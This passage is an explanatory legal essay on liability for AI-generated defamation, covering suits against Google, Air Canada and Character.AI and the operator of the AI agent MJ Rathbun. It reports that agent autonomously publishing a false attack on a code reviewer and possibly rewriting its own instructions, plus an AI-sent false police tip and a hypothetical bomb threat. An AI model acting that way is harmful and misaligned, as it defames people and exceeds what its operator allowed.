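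Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, appears to be a private claimant, so negligence should be enough, and it can point to lost contracts. The company sued Google in March 2025 after its sales staff noticed customers cancelling. According to the complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had found claims through Google that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but the government had never sued the company.

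The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes a libel suit over a claim in Google's AI Overview. The Overview cited sources, but the complaint alleges that none of them contained the claim. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the business's chief executive had told them that Google was wrong. The article considers the case considerably stronger than earlier ones.

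Wolf River still has to show what Google should have done differently, and no court appears to have ruled on that yet. Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025. In January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline that began when Wolf River put its losses at $24.7 million.

Satterfield (2026), in *When AI defames, is a human to blame?*, reports on another claim, a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case that is testing how the law treats AI-generated content.

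### Warnings and a chatbot's confession

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Google over 22 statements that he says its AI tools made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that a nonexistent ex-wife had accused him of stalking, and that he had taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Google doesn't contend that any of these claims are true. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a similar claim about the riot and then dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

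On 24 July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the suit. At that stage she had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations, and in Delaware he only had to describe a claim that could possibly succeed, a lower standard than in federal court. She did not endorse his account of what happened, but her ruling lets him demand evidence from Google.

For the purposes of the motion, Google and Starbuck agree that he is a public figure, so he must prove actual malice. His simplest theory is that Google knew about the falsehoods because he had told it. He complained publicly in December 2023 about Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, and an employee who tried to help him later resigned. He then wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both letters before any of the 22 statements appeared.

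Adams thought it possible that the letters described the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for policing the outputs, and that those people did nothing. Google objected that Starbuck had told its lawyers rather than its engineers. She would not assume that the lawyers had no responsibility for the outputs, because few courts have considered how to attribute knowledge when the alleged defamer is an AI system, and because managing such a system is "certainly a team effort".

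In *Walters*, by contrast, there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. A sufficiently specific warning can supply that knowledge. A newspaper that reprints a story after a complaint repeats the same disputed sentences, but a model generates new text each time, so a complaint about false statements it made in July may not give the company notice of those it makes in August. Knowing that a model sometimes makes things up was not enough even for negligence in *Walters*, but a company that knows its model keeps making one particular false claim about one man is much closer to actual malice.

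James Keene, a former FBI operative, is suing Google in a federal court in Illinois, where a judge let part of his case go ahead in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) sets out the amended complaint he filed the following month. Keene says he told Google in May 2025 that its AI Overviews included a false claim that he was serving a life sentence, and that Google privately apologised for an "unknown error". He says an Overview repeated the claim in June 2026. If he can prove this, Google will struggle to argue that nobody there knew about the claim. The complaint also includes newer statements, such as a description of him as a former drug kingpin. His early warnings would be weaker evidence of what Google knew about those.

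The same reasoning could apply to the operator of an AI agent. Once someone writes to the operator to say which sentence is false and why, the operator can no longer argue that they hadn't read it. MJ Rathbun's operator learned that people were angry about the attack on Shambaugh, but it is less clear whether the operator learned which details were false.

Starbuck also alleges that Google's chatbot admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias designed to damage the reputation" of people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google answered that Starbuck can't call the chatbot an incorrigible liar and then rely on its word, and suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the admissions. Adams kept both admissions in the case. She called Starbuck's theory sensational, but thought the chatbot might be able to examine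 its own design and report on it accurately.

The possibility is slim. Since a model only continues the text it is given, a conversation full of accusations of bias makes a confession likely. The model has no access to its makers' motives, or to a count of its users unless other software supplies one. The confession is therefore poor evidence of Google's intentions, just as MJ Rathbun's confused comment about having deployed itself was poor evidence of who ran it.

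Google's internal messages, training instructions and usage records would be much better evidence than the chatbot's statements, and Starbuck can now ask for them. Even if the chatbot were right, the malice would belong to the employees who engineered the bias. The theory uses the chatbot's statements as evidence of what people intended, so it wouldn't help a claimant if the false statement about them came from a system that nobody had biased against them.

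### When the law requires intent

Defamation at least allows a private claimant to win by proving carelessness. Several other laws on deception don't.

| Wrong | What the defendant must have known or intended |
|---|---|
| Fraud | Knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and meant the victim to rely on it |
| Criminal impersonation (New York) | Pretended to be another person, intending to gain a benefit or to injure or defraud somebody |
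| Publishing an intimate deepfake (federal) | Knowingly published the image |
| Giving police false information (Pennsylvania) | Pretended to have information about an offence while knowing they had none |

The kettle seller would probably escape a fraud claim if he had not read the review. It is false, and shoppers may have spent money because of it, but he meant to sell kettles and did not know about the invented nurse. A New York prosecutor who charged him with impersonation would also have trouble proving intent, and would have to persuade a court that an invented nurse counts as another person.

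The federal offence comes from the Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers sexual images of real people, including realistic fakes, and separately requires platforms to remove them. When the victim is an adult, the prosecution must prove that the defendant knowingly published the image and that the publication was intended to cause harm or did cause it. If an AI agent told to attract attention made and posted such an image while its operator slept, the harm would be the same as if he had posted it himself, but it would be hard to say that he knowingly published it.

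People can't avoid these laws by leaving the wording to a machine. A fraudster who tells an AI agent to get money out of pensioners with whatever story works intends to deceive them, even if he never reads the messages, because his intent attaches to the plan. These laws have a gap when an operator has an innocent or merely careless purpose and the AI agent pursues it by deceiving people. The two cases can be hard to tell apart from outside. Shambaugh had three nights of activity data and still gave odds of one in five that the operator had ordered or foreseen the attack.

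Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has warned that an AI agent might act in ways the law would punish in a person, yet "no one could be liable under current law". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the remark from a Bloomberg report, in which legal experts also noted that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent.

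If a person had sent the Philadelphia tip, claiming to have witnessed a killing they knew nothing about, their conduct would fit Pennsylvania's offence. But Claude wrote it, and a model cannot be prosecuted. Anthropic says nobody there had told Claude to contact the police or knew at the time that it had. American law can attribute an employee's knowledge to a company, but somebody must first have had that knowledge.

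Weil's warning covers liability in general, which goes a little too far, because victims can still sue for negligence when they suffer a loss that the law recognises. The warning seems right about criminal liability, although people will disagree about how much that matters. Criminal law usually, and deliberately, spares people who had no guilty mind. The worry is that an operator can now arrange to have no guilty mind while the deception still takes place.

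### Risky agents without intentions

*The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, proposes judging the behaviour of AI programs by objective standards instead of by intention. The programs have no intentions of the kind the law requires, so a rule that depends on intention may protect anybody who uses one. Under the proposal, the people and companies who design, deploy and use the programs would be responsible when the programs' behaviour falls short of the standards.

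The law already has such standards. It sometimes presumes that people intend the foreseeable consequences of what they do. In other cases it requires reasonable care or imposes strict liability, regardless of what the defendant was thinking.

American consumer law has a rule of this kind that would fit the kettle seller's case. Since October 2024 the Federal Trade Commission has barred businesses from writing, creating or selling reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, even if the business doesn't intend to deceive. He might still reply that his AI agent wrote and created the reviews. A rule that doesn't require intent can still require an author, so the dispute would shift from whether anyone intended to deceive to who wrote the reviews.

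Defamation is a harder test because the First Amendment limits what states may do. The proposal changes little for private claimants, since negligence is already an objective standard. A court could ask whether a reasonable operator would have read the posts or restricted what the AI agent could write about named people. It could also borrow an idea from the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, whom Dickinson cites, and compare the AI system's performance with that of humans and other algorithms. For an AI agent with a blog, that might mean comparing how often it publishes damaging falsehoods with how often human bloggers do.

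In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not impose strict liability (liability without fault) for defaming a private person, although a later decision left some doubt about statements on purely private matters. Stanciuc describes a draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan that would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Such a rule might work for an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers, but applying it to false statements would conflict with *Gertz*.

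Ayres and Balkin compare defamation by AI to an injury from a badly designed product. This comparison may be compatible with *Gertz*, which requires defamation claimants to show fault. Dickinson notes that design defect claims have moved towards negligence, because the claimant generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design was available.

The main conflict is over public figures. Actual malice depends on what the publisher knew or suspected, so a court that presumed knowledge from foreseeable consequences would abandon the test. Ayres and Balkin would accept that because, in their view, the rule exists to keep people from being frightened out of discussing public affairs, and a program can't be frightened.

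Fear of damages can lead the people who would have to pay them to suppress true statements too. A company that faced negligence claims from every politician its chatbot got wrong might have it refuse to discuss politicians, and readers would lose the true answers along with the false ones. This objection to relaxing actual malice is weaker when an operator lets an AI agent publish accusations unread. The operator could avoid most of the risk by reading each post first, which would slow the AI agent down but needn't suppress anything true. So Ayres and Balkin have a better argument for relaxing the requirement in MJ Rathbun's case than in Google's. Cason and Adams both applied the ordinary test to the company behind the chatbot. Under that test, a politician defamed by an AI agent must still find a person who knew or suspected that the post was false.

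## When is the person who runs an AI agent liable for what it publishes?

Employers sometimes have to pay for false statements they never saw. If the kettle seller had hired an assistant to post reviews, a court could make him pay for what she wrote even if he hadn't read it. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, which means being liable for someone else's wrong because of your relationship to them. The rules come from agency law, and judges developed them for people, so it helps to see how they would apply to the assistant before considering an operator who left the writing to an AI agent, though they seem an obvious way to hold the operator liable too.

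### The rules for a human assistant

American courts often start from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law. An agency relationship arises when one person, the principal, shows that they want another to act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees. The legal agent then owes the principal loyalty and must follow lawful instructions.

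Suppose the seller tells his assistant to "promote the product" and she posts the night nurse's review. She had actual authority to post it if she reasonably believed, from what he had told or shown her, that he wanted her to. Because no instruction covers everything, actual authority includes implied authority to fill in the details. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a legal agent who has to send a document by overnight mail and may choose the carrier. If the principal set a limit of $100 and the agent spent $150, the agent would owe the other $50. An assistant told to promote a kettle probably couldn't reasonably believe that the seller wanted a review from an invented customer, but she could if he had laughed at her last fake review and asked for more.

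Apparent authority requires that outsiders reasonably believe in it and that the principal did something to create that belief. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, adds that apparent authority can never arise solely from the acts of the supposed legal agent. The nurse's review doesn't meet this test, because shoppers don't think she speaks for the seller. They trust her because she seems unconnected to him.

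An employer is also liable for torts (civil wrongs such as defamation or negligence) that an employee commits within the scope of employment. Under the Restatement, a legal agent counts as an employee if the principal directs how they do the work, or is entitled to direct it, even if the work is unpaid. The scope of employment covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any of the employer's purposes. The review falls within the scope because the assistant wrote it to sell his kettles. A rule against fake reviews wouldn't necessarily protect him from liability, since employees can break rules while doing their jobs.

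The seller could also become liable afterwards, by ratification. A principal who accepts, in words or by conduct, what somebody did on his behalf is in the same position as if he had authorised it beforehand. He generally has to know the important facts, but he can't rely on his ignorance if he knew he was missing some and accepted the act anyway.

The Restatement has a separate rule for torts committed by communicating, including defamation and misrepresentation. A principal is liable when a legal agent commits one while speaking, or claiming to speak, on the principal's behalf and with apparent authority. If a press officer uses the company's letterhead to spread a lie about a personal enemy, the company may have to pay even though it gained nothing from the lie. People believed the lie partly because the company had given her the letterhead.

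### Why software does not qualify

All these rules assume two persons, one of whom has agreed, or appears to have agreed, to work for the other. Under a comment in the Restatement, a computer program is an instrument of the person using it and cannot be a principal or a legal agent. Kleinberger (2011), an agency-law textbook, similarly excludes machines and programs, "even when serving an intermediary function". *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that an agency relationship requires consent, fiduciary duties and a shared understanding between two legal persons, and that AI systems are not legal persons.

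If an AI agent can't commit a tort, its operator can't be vicariously liable for one. But under the same comment in the Restatement, a program that malfunctions, even in a way its user did not expect, is treated legally like any other malfunctioning instrument. A plaintiff could therefore argue that the publication was the operator's own act.

### Treating the words as the operator's own

Air Canada tried to put some distance between itself and its chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) recounts the dispute. In 2022 the chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount later. The airline then refused the discount because he should have asked for it before flying. It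 argued that he could have found the correct policy by following a link the chatbot gave him, and that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. (In the decision, that phrase is the tribunal's summary of what the airline's argument amounted to.)

The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, held that Air Canada was "responsible for all the information on its website", whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including fees. Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the website, so he didn't have to decide whether a chatbot can be a legal agent.

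*Moffatt* is a small case that binds no other court, but its approach is sensible, and it applies even when the company's name doesn't appear next to the words. A man who shouts a lie through a megaphone under a false name has still told the lie. By the same reasoning, the nurse's review is the seller's statement, because the seller gave the AI agent a login and set it to work.

Contract law reached a similar position decades ago. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, though the program isn't an agent in the legal sense. Two such programs can form a contract between their users even if no individual knew about it or reviewed the terms. If the seller's AI agent orders 500 kettles from a wholesaler while he sleeps, he can't get out of the contract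 merely because he didn't know about the order.

The contract rule determines whose act the order was, which is often enough for a contract claim. Defamation also requires fault. *Moffatt* likewise required more than attribution, because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, and Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Treating the words as the operator's own therefore answers the argument that somebody else published them, but it doesn't show that the operator was careless.

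### Treating the AI agent like an employee

The other approach is to apply agency law by analogy. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, is often cited as an example. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants, and a rejected applicant alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was only a software vendor. Mukherjee and Chang recount that in July 2024 the court rejected a theory that Workday was an employment agency but let the case proceed on the theory that it was an agent of the employers. The court found it plausible that the employers had delegated a traditional hiring function to Workday, whose tools recommended some candidates and rejected others. The judge warned that distinguishing software decision-makers from human ones would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

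The alleged legal agent in *Mobley* is Workday, not its software. Workday can make agreements, owe duties and pay damages, so the court didn't have to extend the definition of an agent to software. The discrimination statutes also define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and defamation law has no equivalent. In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed age claims to go ahead as a group, and in August it added to the list of Workday features involved. None of these orders decided whether the software discriminates.

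The reasoning in *Mobley* would be most useful if the kettle seller had hired a marketing firm that ran AI agents for its clients. The firm could be his legal agent in the ordinary sense, even though software did the posting. When the operator runs the AI agent himself, there is no company in between to be his legal agent.

A bolder analogy would treat the AI agent as an employee. Mihailis Diamantis proposed something like this for corporations in *Employed Algorithms* (2023). Liability would depend on whether the company controls the algorithm and benefits from it. The appeal is that a business couldn't reduce its liability by replacing staff with software that does the same job.

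The analogy between an AI agent and an employee does not fully hold for defamation. In *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a newspaper publisher whose reporter had knowingly invented parts of a story about a bereaved family. The claim was for invasion of privacy, but it required the same knowledge or recklessness that public figures must prove in defamation. The publisher was vicariously liable because the reporter knew he was writing falsehoods and did so as part of his job. An AI agent has no knowledge or carelessness in the legal sense, so its operator cannot be vicariously liable on that basis. A court that held the operator liable anyway would come close to imposing the liability without fault that *Gertz* forbids. To avoid this, it would have to judge the agent's behaviour by an objective standard, as Ayres and Balkin suggest, or find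 fault in the operator.

Riedl and Desai also point out that human legal agents know they may face damages or even prosecution if they exceed their authority, which gives them a reason to stay within it that software lacks. They are writing about online shopping, but one of the hypothetical cases they cite involves a false statement. A student asks an AI agent to get him out of a boring lecture, and it phones in a bomb threat. If a human friend did this, the student could say he never authorised it, and the police would arrest the friend. If the student could give the same answer about software, only the people who had to evacuate the building would suffer any consequences. Courts that apply agency law to AI agents should therefore be careful about adopting its limits on authority, because those limits assume that the legal agent can be sued or prosecuted for exceeding them.

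### Reading the operator's fault from the software

Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* starts from the problem that an AI system can't have a guilty mind. But people chose its goals, permissions and safeguards, and those choices leave records. The article proposes that courts use three features of the system as evidence of what those people intended, foresaw and guarded against. Mukherjee and Chang call this a "permeable" legal fiction, meant to let a court look through the AI to the people behind it. Corporate personhood, by contrast, puts a legal person between the victim and the shareholders.

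The table applies the three tests to the AI agent MJ Rathbun, which the article doesn't discuss.

| Feature of the AI system | What it is evidence of | Where a court would look | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | The objective the system optimises, its instructions and its fine-tuning data | Fix bugs and blog about it, with strong opinions and without backing down; no stated goal of harming anyone |
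| Predictive processing | Foresight | Risk scores, logged warnings, and risks reflected in the training data | Unknown, because the operator has not released the private logs |
| Safety architecture | Care | Filters, testing, and points where a person must approve an action | A short rule against being an asshole or leaking private information; no approval before posting |

Mukherjee and Chang divide blame using a diagram with a point for each person, company and AI system, and lines for what each did to the next. Each line has a weight, which a court would judge rather than calculate. In their example, a user asks an AI system called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it launches other bots that copy large amounts of protected material. The developer bears most of the blame if the user knew nothing, and both bear it if the user was exploiting a known weakness.

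The test for care is the most useful one for operators, because permissions are easy to check and the operator usually chose them. The test for foresight is less convincing. Mukherjee and Chang would count risks reflected in a model's training data as things its developer should have known, although they concede that courts would have to work out how far this goes. A large model's training data describes practically every way of hurting people, so on a broad reading practically any harm would be foreseeable. For public figures, the idea also conflicts with *Sullivan*, under which information in a publisher's files doesn't count as knowledge. A logged warning that the operator received and ignored would be far better evidence of foresight.

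Tracing design choices and permissions is easier than working out who contributed which words. This approach is still a proposal, however, and a court can ask most of the same questions under ordinary negligence law.

### Carelessness in instructing and supervising

A court can ask whether an AI agent's operator was careless without deciding what the agent is. California's general rule, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, is that people are liable for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care in managing their "property or person". The Restatement likewise makes principals liable for their own negligence in choosing, training or supervising a legal agent. An operator who gives software control of an account and leaves it unsupervised is still managing property, and can be negligent in doing so.

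In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that tort law needs only targeted adjustments to deal with AI agents. He points out that courts have found ways to handle uncertain causation in medical negligence, where it is often unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient, in response to others' claim that AI is too unpredictable for the usual rules on causation. He also distinguishes people who chose to rely on an AI system from people who had no say in its use. Someone whom an AI agent defames is in the second group, and could not have protected themselves by reading the terms of service.

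American courts generally don't allow a separate negligence claim for injury to reputation that would get around the limits on defamation. Carelessness still matters within defamation, because a person can be careless about whether a statement is true and can also publish it through carelessness, for example by leaving a libellous letter where others are bound to read it. An operator who sets up a blog for an AI agent and tells it to post is unlikely to succeed in denying publication, so the dispute will mostly be about how much care the operator took to make sure the posts were true.

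One way to judge reasonable care is a formula that Judge Learned Hand used in a 1947 case about a runaway barge, and that Mukherjee and Chang build into their test of safeguards. A person is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose that reading a post before it goes out costs the operator $5 worth of time, that one post in a thousand contains a damaging falsehood, and that the average loss is $20,000. The expected loss is $20 a post, so it is careless not to read them. Courts rarely have figures like these, but the comparison shows why the low cost of reading a blog post counts against an operator who didn't read it.

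### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section covers operators as well as developers, and it isn't limited to physical injury. The governor signed the bill that created it, AB 316, in October 2025, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

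The law bars a defence that, as far as the Senate Judiciary Committee knew, no defendant had won with. The committee cited *Moffatt* as an example of someone trying it. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed an earlier version of the bill because they feared it would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Senators amended the bill in September 2025, clarifying its effect on defences and evidence, according to a floor analysis (California Legislature, 2025). The final version lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

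The bill may be even narrower than that suggests. An operator can't argue that the AI acted on its own, but he can argue that he couldn't have foreseen what it would do, and offer much the same evidence. Claimants still have to prove every element of their case, and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, said it didn't make that any easier. In defamation, they have to prove fault, which is the main difficulty when the operator hasn't read the text.

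An AI agent's autonomy does not by itself settle whether its operator is liable. When foreseeability is at issue, the court will ask what the operator told the agent to do, what it could post without approval, and what he did when complaints arrived.

### MJ Rathbun's operator

If the operator ordered the attack, which Shambaugh thinks unlikely, the case is fairly simple. Someone who tells software to attack a named person has used it as a tool to publish the result, so no analogy with employment is needed. The operator might not have known that some details were invented, but commissioning an attack and publishing it unchecked would be hard to call careful.

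The operator says they neither ordered the post nor read it. If that is true, apparent authority would not help Shambaugh, because readers of the blog saw only the name MJ Rathbun and couldn't have believed that a particular person had authorised the post. The Restatement also has rules for principals whose existence is hidden, but they protect people who lost something by relying on a legal agent's conduct, such as a supplier who shipped goods, and Shambaugh did not rely on any such conduct.

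The comparison with an employee works better. The operator had told MJ Rathbun to use the blog to "document engagement on GitHub", so a post about a rejected code submission is on topic. The operator's usual messages also included "respond how you want", which let it choose its own tone. A human contributor who wrote the same post would still have been doing the job, though badly. The rule against being an asshole wouldn't change that, just as a politeness policy doesn't excuse a shop when a clerk slanders a customer. But while the analogy gives Shambaugh an employer to hold responsible, it doesn't supply an employee who was at fault, and he would still have to prove fault.

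Negligence seems to be his best claim against the operator, who gave the AI agent strong opinions and a blog, told it not to ask for guidance, and left any review until after it published. Reviewing afterwards might be good enough for a log that only the operator can see, but on a public blog everybody else can read a false accusation at least as soon as the operator can.

The AI agent MJ Rathbun may have written some of the combative lines in its own personality file. If so, its operator is less to blame for the wording, but would still have to explain why they let the agent rewrite its own instructions and supervised the results so loosely.

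The operator could argue that they set up a coding assistant, gave it no malicious instruction and had no warning that it would attack a reviewer. Riedl and Desai's view in 2025 gives this defence some support. They thought it increasingly unlikely that an AI agent with a harmless objective would choose a plan that overtly hurts people, because developers train models to avoid such plans. A jury might accept the defence, particularly since Shambaugh himself thinks the attack was the first of its kind. The argument would be much weaker for anyone who set up a similar agent after the story spread.

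### Leaving the post online

The operator's conduct after publication may matter more than their earlier conduct. When MJ Rathbun told the operator of angry reactions to a comment that linked to the post, they replied only that the agent should act more professionally. In their own account, given six days after the attack, the operator called the post "some kind of takedown blog post", so they knew by then that it existed and that it was a takedown.

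Ratification does not fit these facts well. The doctrine covers acts that a person did, or claimed to do, on the principal's behalf, and MJ Rathbun was not a person and did not claim to speak for anybody. Even if the doctrine applied by analogy, a reprimand does not usually express approval. The reply can be read at least as easily as mild disapproval from somebody who hadn't looked into the matter.

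But not looking wouldn't necessarily protect them. A principal who knows he is missing facts and accepts the act anyway can still ratify it. An operator who hears of angry reactions to a post and doesn't open it is in a similar position. Keeping the AI agent running is further evidence of acceptance. Shambaugh suspects the operator was too interested in watching the experiment to "pull the plug". If a message from those six days confirmed this, the argument for ratification would be considerably stronger.

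A person can be liable for the continued publication of a defamatory statement even if whoever made it wasn't acting for them. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, this applies to someone who knows the statement is on display on their property and intentionally and unreasonably fails to remove it. In the California case *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), somebody had written on the wall of a tavern's men's room that a woman was available for sex. Her husband phoned and asked the bartender to remove it. The bartender said he was busy and would get to it when he could, and it was still there later that evening. The appeals court let her claim against the tavern's owners go to a jury, although nobody suggested that they had written the words.

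The operator of a blog has more control over it than a publican has over a lavatory wall. Shambaugh's first post had publicly disputed MJ Rathbun's version of events. The operator later published their own account of events on the blog, so they could presumably have deleted a page as well. Leaving the attack up was therefore a choice from the day they wrote about it at the latest, and possibly earlier if they had opened the link.

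The operator could cite the single-publication rule, which most states follow. Under it, a web page counts as published once, on the day it first appears, and leaving it up creates no new claim. But the rule is designed for original publishers, so an operator who relies on it accepts that they published the attack and must again defend how carelessly they did so. The operator could instead deny having published it, but they would then start to look like the tavern owner.

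They could also reply that Shambaugh wanted the record kept, since he asked GitHub not to delete the account. Consent can defeat a defamation claim, but he made the request after the damage had begun, and he wanted evidence of what had happened to him. Preserving evidence doesn't require leaving an accusation uncorrected on a public blog. At most, the request might limit what he could recover for the period after he made it.

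### Can an operator be blamed for what nobody could predict?

An operator can object that all this holds people responsible for things they couldn't control. He chose neither the words nor the model's training, and the same instructions might produce a harmless post one day and a libel the next. Mukherjee and Chang agree that this autonomy weakens the control and foreseeability on which vicarious liability depends. They also describe how whichever human is closest can be blamed. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company over its self-driving system but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

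The objection fails because an operator can control whether an agent publishes without controlling each sentence it writes. The Restatement's test for employment is whether the principal controls the work or has the right to control it, so an employer doesn't avoid liability by never using that right. The operator of an AI agent can usually withdraw the agent's login, require approval before it posts or switch it off. MJ Rathbun's operator could have done any of these at any time.

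A harm can be foreseeable even if no one could have predicted its exact form. Nobody could have guessed that the agent would accuse a volunteer on a charting library of insecurity. But an operator who knows that models invent facts, and who tells one to be opinionated in public, can foresee that it might make false statements about people. The agent's unpredictability is then a reason to supervise it.

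A person who runs an AI agent may be liable even if everybody else runs such software the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two barges sank in a storm that a radio could have warned the crews about, and the tugboat owners argued that few tugs carried radios for weather reports. Judge Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole trade can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Mukherjee and Chang apply the case to developers who ignore warnings in their own systems' logs, but it applies just as well to hobbyists who let their agents post without approval.

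The objection is stronger against a duty to read everything, since an AI agent that must wait for its operator at every step isn't much use. If only one post in ten thousand contains a damaging falsehood, the expected harm from the same $20,000 loss falls to $2 a post, too little to justify $5 worth of reading. But nearly all the risk comes from posts that name real people. If one post in twenty does, reading only those costs an average of 25 cents a post, which is well worth it. The operator could also keep the agent's working notes private, as MJ Rathbun's operator could have done, and publish only the ones that somebody had checked.

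An operator might read every post about a named person, look up the sources and still miss an error that any careful editor would have missed. Mukherjee and Chang would find no fault if a reasonable person couldn't have predicted the harm and no flaw in the safeguards allowed it. Ordinary negligence law leads to much the same result. The person defamed would then recover nothing from the operator, as with a newspaper that took reasonable care and still got the story wrong.

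## When is the company that built the model or the agent software liable?

An operator who took reasonable care may owe nothing, and one who uses a false name may never be made to pay. Someone harmed by an AI agent might then seek compensation from the companies that built it, usually one that developed the model and another that developed the agent software. Mark Walters's defeat against OpenAI shows how hard it can be to win a defamation claim against a developer. Another option is product liability, which makes companies that sell a product pay for harm its defects cause, even to people who didn't buy it. Florida's Supreme Court extended it to bystanders in 1976, in a case about a road grader. Scott Shambaugh was a bystander of sorts when MJ Rathbun attacked him, since he hadn't bought, installed or agreed to anything.

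### Three kinds of defect

Most American courts distinguish manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn. The American Law Institute defines all three in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998).

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a kettle that leaves the factory with a cracked handle. The seller is liable however careful it was. Software rarely has this kind of defect, because every copy is the same. A corrupted download that skipped an approval step might qualify, but an invented fact probably wouldn't. The model is designed to pick its words partly by chance, and every copy has the same odds of producing a given libel. This weakens any argument by a claimant that the libel is like the one bad kettle in ten thousand.

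A design defect affects the whole product line. Under the Restatement, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Some states ask instead whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. For agent software, the obvious alternative is to require a person's approval before the agent publishes a post about a named individual. The developer could also keep the agent's working notes private by default, or prevent it from editing its own personality file. OpenClaw's default personality file included an invitation for the agent to edit it.

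A developer could raise several objections to the approval step. Operators might approve posts without reading them. Software that looks for names would miss a description such as "the maintainer who closed my request". The developer may also already offer approval as an option, in which case the dispute is about the default setting. The safeguard is less useful for these reasons, but it takes little work to add, and an expert could measure its remaining benefit by running the same thousand tasks with and without the approval step and counting the false accusations that get through.

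The model developer has less control over posting. An alternative design would have to change the model's training, perhaps to make it more reluctant to write attacks on private people. Such a change is harder to specify, and it could make the model refuse to write a fair complaint about a builder.

In a failure-to-warn claim, the claimant must show that reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk. An agent-software developer could warn operators that models invent facts about people and that somebody should read posts about people before the agent publishes them. But the person harmed never sees that warning, so it helps only if the operator acts on it, and MJ Rathbun's operator doesn't seem like someone who would have. Under the Restatement, a warning is also no substitute for a safer design that the developer could reasonably have adopted.

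### The Character.AI ruling

The best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had talked for months to chatbots that play characters on the app Character.AI, and had come to feel that he was in love with one of them. Garcia sued the company behind the app, its two founders, and Google, their former employer.

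On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* go ahead. She had to take Garcia's allegations as true at that stage, so she made no finding about what happened.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Conway noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. Courts had rejected product liability claims over video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product when a claimant alleged that it had distracted a driver and caused a crash. Conway likewise held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the chatbots' human mannerisms, and the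 lack of any way to report or filter out indecent content.

The conversations themselves may have harmed Setzer, but Conway reasoned that they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Almost any harmful sentence an app produces is possible only because somebody designed the software to allow it, so a court that applied this reasoning broadly would lose the distinction between an app and its words. On a narrower reading, the claimant must be able to describe the defect without mentioning what was wrong with the words. "It publishes without asking anybody" passes that test because it is equally true of harmless posts, while "It makes false accusations" fails.

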